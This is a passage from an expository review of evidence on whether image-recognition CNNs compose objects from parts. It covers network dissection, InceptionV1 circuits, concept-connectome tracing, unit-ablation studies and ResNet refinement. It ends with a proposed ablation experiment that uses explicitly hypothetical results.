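|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lemon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the active regions also coincide, dissection labels the late unit "bus" in both networks and finds the same order of concepts. But only network P detects the bus by combining its parts. Network Q also has part units, but its bus unit does not use their output.

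One way to tell the networks apart is to use images in which the features appear separately. A red bus activates the late unit in P but not in Q, and a yellow checked tablecloth activates it in Q but not in P. The other way is to change the network by setting the wheel unit to zero. The yellow bus then no longer activates the late unit in P, but Q responds as before.

Network Q still combines simpler features, so the example also distinguishes the claim that object units combine simpler features of some kind from the narrower claim that they combine parts.

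Zhou and colleagues retrained the ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, and the results give the broad claim some support. Of the 117 conv5 units whose concept changed, 47 had old and new concepts with a similar shape, 31 with a similar texture, 18 with a similar colour and 13 with a similar type of object. Only 8 showed no clear similarity. If an object unit draws on simpler features, a modest change in its weights could turn it into a unit for another object that shares them. However, the experiment did not identify which units in earlier layers were involved.

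### Whether parts come before objects

Counts of part and object units are not strong evidence for or against the idea that networks assemble objects from parts. Object units outnumber part units at every layer of AlexNet. In VGG-16, the number of matched parts peaks before the number of objects, as one might expect if networks assembled objects from parts, but only two layers before, and the vocabulary counts halves of objects as parts. A network that assembles objects may still need far fewer part units than object units, because a few wheel units could provide input to every car, bus and bicycle unit in the next layer.

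*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) focuses on parts and gives better evidence. It tested 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, such as a cow's muzzle and a bicycle's saddle. Its main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet images and then to detect objects in a smaller dataset.

The experiment treated each unit as a part detector and made detection easier in several ways. The test images showed only the object, cropped from photographs that the network had seen in training. A program learned to shift and resize each unit's receptive field to fit the part, and a search procedure chose the best combination of units for each part. The score is average precision, which is high if a detector finds most examples of the part with few false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100%.

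| Average precision (%) | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts, best single unit | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| All parts, best combination | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Bicycle wheel, best single unit | 14.2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Person's head, best single unit | 6.6 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 58.2 |

At conv5, the best combination exceeded 30% for 34 of the 105 parts. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos, or parts that help identify the object, such as wheels. The detectors often produced false alarms. If these are ignored, some combination found more than half of the examples for 71 parts. Without the resizing, the average for single conv5 units fell from 19.0% to 6.1%.

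On average, then, parts are easiest to detect in the last convolutional layer, where object units are also most common, so parts do not form a separate level below objects. Bicycle wheels are an exception, and they fit the narrow claim: the best single wheel unit is in conv4, where a conv5 unit could use it. In an AlexNet trained on Places, the kind of network the dissection counts come from, there is even less sign of a part stage, since the score for combinations hardly changed over the last three layers (17.5%, 17.6% and 18.1%).

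Part units in the last convolutional layer could still contribute to recognising objects in later layers, since the final outputs of a network trained to recognise objects are scores for objects. To see which units matter for these scores, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set each of the 256 conv5 units to zero in turn. On average, only 9 units made a clear difference to the score for a given class.

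They also asked annotators what each unit responded to in the ten images of each class that activated it most strongly. For a typical class, 7% of all conv5 units matched a part, compared with 40% of the units that mattered for that class. Another 30% of the important units matched other patterns, mostly pieces of parts or groups of parts, and 18% matched nothing the annotators could name.

Setting all the important units for a class to zero lowered the class's average score by 48.6 points, from 69.2. Removing the roughly 247 other units lowered it by 28.8 points. This is fairly good evidence that the network uses part units to recognise objects. The experiment did not test object units, because the researchers measured the network's output and removed the part units together with other important units.

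### Circuits in the weights

Reading a unit's weights is the most direct way to find out what it combines. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020). They call a group of related units and the weights between them a circuit.

Their best-supported circuit detects curves. A curve unit receives input from earlier units that respond to shorter curves, with a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each earlier unit. If the earlier unit responds to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, and if it responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The curve unit therefore responds when there is a suitable short piece of curve at each point along its length.

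*Zoom In* also suggests setting the weights by hand according to this explanation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the resulting artificial units respond to synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations much as the learned units do. This is strong evidence that the network builds features from simpler ones, but curves are much simpler than objects.

For objects, the clearest example is a car unit in mixed4c, a layer in the later half of the network. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its window and to car windows at the top, so it resembles network P but also requires the parts to be in the right places. A set of reading notes on the essay, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, lists car body as a third input. A unit that responds to car bodies may already be close to a car detector, so the car unit might not be composed only from simpler features.

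An input's contribution to a unit is its weight multiplied by its response, so the weights alone do not determine how much each input contributes. Suppose a car unit receives input from a wheel unit with a weight of 2 and a response of 1, and from a car-body unit with a weight of 0.5 and a response of 8. The wheel unit adds 2 to the car unit's total, and the car-body unit adds 4. To find out whether the car unit depends on input from the wheel unit, one would have to measure the responses too.

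Another circuit detects dog heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. An intermediate unit for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They also mention more direct routes by which such pieces influence the later head units, so the network may use some of both methods.

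The layer after the car unit creates a problem for any argument based on unit labels. It has no comparable car unit and instead spreads the car information over several units that respond mainly to dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. Dissection would probably label these units dog detectors. If a later unit for a tow truck has large weights on them, a reader relying on the labels would wrongly conclude that the network composes tow trucks from dog features.

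These circuits show that a trained network can compose an object from parts, but not how common this is. The researchers chose the examples, call their general claims speculative, and say their evidence that similar circuits form in other networks is anecdotal.

### Tracing concepts between layers

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) searched for links between concepts more systematically, using an automatic method on several networks, one object class at a time. Their concepts are patterns of activity across a whole layer, so a concept does not have to correspond to a single unit.

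The method starts with 50 images of a class, such as tow trucks. A program divides each image into regions where a layer's activations are similar, then groups similar regions from different images. Each group counts as a concept, and a person can look at the regions to see what they have in common.

To link two concepts, the program first finds the direction in the earlier layer that best separates the earlier concept from random images. It then calculates whether a small step in this direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. The strength of the link is

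link strength = (regions where the step brings the activations closer) / (all regions of the later concept)

Suppose the later concept has 40 regions and a step towards "wheel" brings 34 of them closer. The strength is then 34 / 40 = 0.85. It measures how consistent the effect is, not how large, so a tiny effect in all 40 regions would score 1.

In VGG-16, the method found a concept of a wheel on the road in the ninth convolutional layer, with links from concepts of wheels and asphalt in the eighth. In GoogLeNet, late concepts for jays had links from bird parts and from tree branches and other background. These results fit the broad claim better than a simple sequence from parts to objects, because a later concept often combines part of an object with its surroundings.

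The number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 between 30% and 40% of the way through the networks, then fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. Near the end, more than half of a ResNet-50's concepts for a tow truck were mostly background, compared with only one of a transformer's.

Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing one in each of four layers. This impaired recognition of the correct class more than suppressing random directions did. Concepts with stronger chains of links to the output also tended to produce a higher score for the class. Both tests measure effects on the network's final output, so neither confirms an individual link, such as the one from wheels to a wheel on the road.

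Some of the hierarchy also comes from the method. The program divides the last layer first and then looks for smaller regions inside the ones it has already found. Concepts in earlier layers therefore tend to be pieces of those in later layers, whatever the network computes. The links are better evidence of composition than the nesting of the regions, but they come from small hypothetical steps, and removing the wheels altogether could have a different effect.

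### Removing object units from a scene classifier

The best-known removal experiment used the VGG-16 trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues set units in its last convolutional layer to zero and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
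| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Dissection had found that the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 units lowered the network's accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With only those 20 left, overall accuracy was 2.1%, so they are useful mainly for recognizing ski resorts.

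For the average class, as for ski resorts, removing the 20 most important units greatly reduced accuracy, to 53.0%, whereas removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues conclude that object detectors break scene recognition into simpler problems.

This is good evidence for composition, but only for the step from objects to scenes. The experiment removes units in the last convolutional layer and measures a later output, so it does not test how the network computes the responses of the snow and house units. The ski-resort results would be the same whether the house unit combines roofs, doors and windows or responds to a texture that is common on houses.

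Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing whether networks recognize objects from their parts. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, they removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18. In a Places-trained AlexNet, removing a conv5 unit that detects beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. In an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for classes in which wheels are an important part.

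The labels also gave some information about what the units do. A simple classifier, given only how well a conv5 unit matched each dissection concept, predicted which of the 365 scene classes would be most impaired by removing that unit. It was right for 38.7% of the units in two networks not used to train it. The labels of late units therefore reflect more than coincidental overlap between regions, though the prediction was wrong for most units.

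The wheel result supports the narrow claim for ImageNet classes. But the researchers measured only whether the network named the right class, and did not check whether a car unit inside the network stopped responding. The output layers could combine a wheel unit with a car unit that does not depend on wheels.

### Refinement instead of composition

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argue that many layers of a ResNet improve their estimates of the same features instead of building new ones. A ResNet is divided into stages, each a series of blocks whose outputs have the same size. In their view, the first block of a stage gives a rough estimate of the features, the next blocks refine it, and the network moves to a new level of features only between stages.

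In some experiments, researchers removed whole layers from trained networks. In a plain 15-layer VGG network that sorted small images into ten classes, removing any layer raised the error to about 90%, as bad as guessing. In ResNets, removing almost any layer had only a minor effect. Reordering layers within the stages of a 110-layer ResNet increased the error only gradually. If each ResNet layer needed the new features of the layer before, these changes should have raised the error sharply.

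Greff and colleagues also state the idea as an equation. Let *a* be a unit's value after some block of a stage and *A* the final value that it approaches. If the blocks refine one feature, then

average of (a − A) over all images = 0

In a ResNet-50 tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block.

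The average is a weak test because a unit can pass it while changing its feature completely. Suppose a unit responds with 2 to dogs and 0 to cats after one block, and with 0 to dogs and 2 to cats at the end of the stage. The differences are 2 and −2, so they average zero over equal numbers of dogs and cats. The shrinking spread is also less conclusive than it looks. Each block adds a change to its input, so fewer changes remain after a later block, and the spread would usually shrink whether those changes refine a feature or replace it.

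Jastrzębski and colleagues looked more closely at what the blocks do and found both kinds of behaviour. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the network's error. If a block adds a small change *F* to its input *h*, the new loss is approximately

loss(h + F) ≈ loss(h) + F · g

where *g* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A change that points away from *g* makes the last term negative and so reduces the loss. The changes did tend to point this way, most clearly in the later blocks, which made small corrections. Many of the images that these blocks rescued had been just on the wrong side of the line between two classes.

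The early blocks made larger changes, especially in two networks designed without the convolutional layers that usually connect the stages. In those networks, the first block's change could be twice as large as its input, and removing the block ruined the network's accuracy. In standard designs, the connecting layers seem to make more of these changes. The experiments used small images, so the changes may be distributed differently across the layers of an ImageNet classifier.

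Other evidence for refinement comes from networks that apply the same filters repeatedly. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) reports that one such network with 12 million weights and an effective depth of 15 layers performed almost exactly as well as an ordinary 15-layer ResNet with 31 million weights. A network evidently does not need separate filters for early and late features. But the same filters can compute something new on each pass because their input has changed, so reuse is compatible with composition.

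A study of single channels limits the refinement view further. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, generated one image that strongly activated a channel's input to a block and another that strongly activated the block's own contribution. He then compared how the channel's output responded to each:

mix ratio = (response to the input's image) / (response to the block's image)

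Responses of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 4, so the old feature mostly passes through. Responses of 1 and 10 give a ratio of 0.1, so the block mostly overwrites it. A ratio near 1 means the channel responds to both.

Overwriting dominated in the blocks that begin a new stage, as the refinement view predicts. Within stages, many channels kept or mixed their features, but others changed them. In the last block, every channel was at the overwriting end, although Longon suggests that the old and new features there are often similar. ResNet-18 has only two blocks per stage, which leaves little room for gradual refinement, so a deeper ResNet might behave differently.

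Some of the mixed channels added a small and a large version of the same pattern, such as small and large black dots, so they responded to the pattern at either size. This is a kind of composition that combines alternatives instead of parts, much as the dog-head circuit combines left-facing and right-facing heads. A follow-up, *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), reports evidence that such channels help the network recognise objects at different sizes.

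There is also little evidence that ResNets work because of refinement in a strict sense. In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) trained ResNets to repeat similar steps and settle on a stable answer. This training gave no useful advantage on standard image tasks or on images with partly hidden objects. Conventionally trained ResNets did not learn to compute this way, although they could have.

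The debate matters less for AlexNet and VGG-16, because they have no residual connections. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025) argues that residual networks favour different functions from plain ones, as well as being easier to train, so findings about one kind should not be assumed to hold for the other. The refinement view does not rule out composition, since it allows for new features between stages. For ResNets, however, it weakens the fourth step of the usual inference, that object units combine the responses of colour, texture and part units. A late object unit may get most of its value from an earlier version of itself, with only small corrections from other units.

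### Testing a car unit

None of the removal studies discussed here reports how a car unit in a later layer responds when the wheel units in an earlier layer are set to zero. InceptionV1's car unit is a natural choice for this experiment, because its weights already suggest that it uses wheels.

A drop in the car unit's response would not be enough by itself, since removing any strongly active units might disturb the next layer. The experiment would need a control that removes the same number of equally active units with other labels, and it would need to measure units for objects without wheels. Invented results for three cases show how one might read them:

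| Change in response after removal | Car unit, wheel units removed | Car unit, control units removed | Dog unit, wheel units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car unit uses the wheel units | −60% | −5% | −3% |
| The car unit hardly uses them | −5% | −5% | −3% |
| Removal disturbs the whole layer | −60% | −55% | −50% |

The second result would count against the narrow claim only if the researchers had found all the relevant wheel units. Networks often have duplicate units, and because of superposition, units with other labels could also carry wheel information. Researchers could check for this by covering the wheels in the photographs. If the car unit responded much less when the wheels were covered but about the same when the wheel units were removed, the information must be reaching it some other way.

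Removing wheel units would test whether the car unit uses wheels, but not whether it needs them in the right place. To test placement, one could keep the same photograph and shift the wheel units' activation maps upwards, so that the next layer receives signals for wheels above the windows. The car unit should respond less if it depends on how the parts are arranged, and about as strongly as before if it only adds up evidence of wheels and windows.
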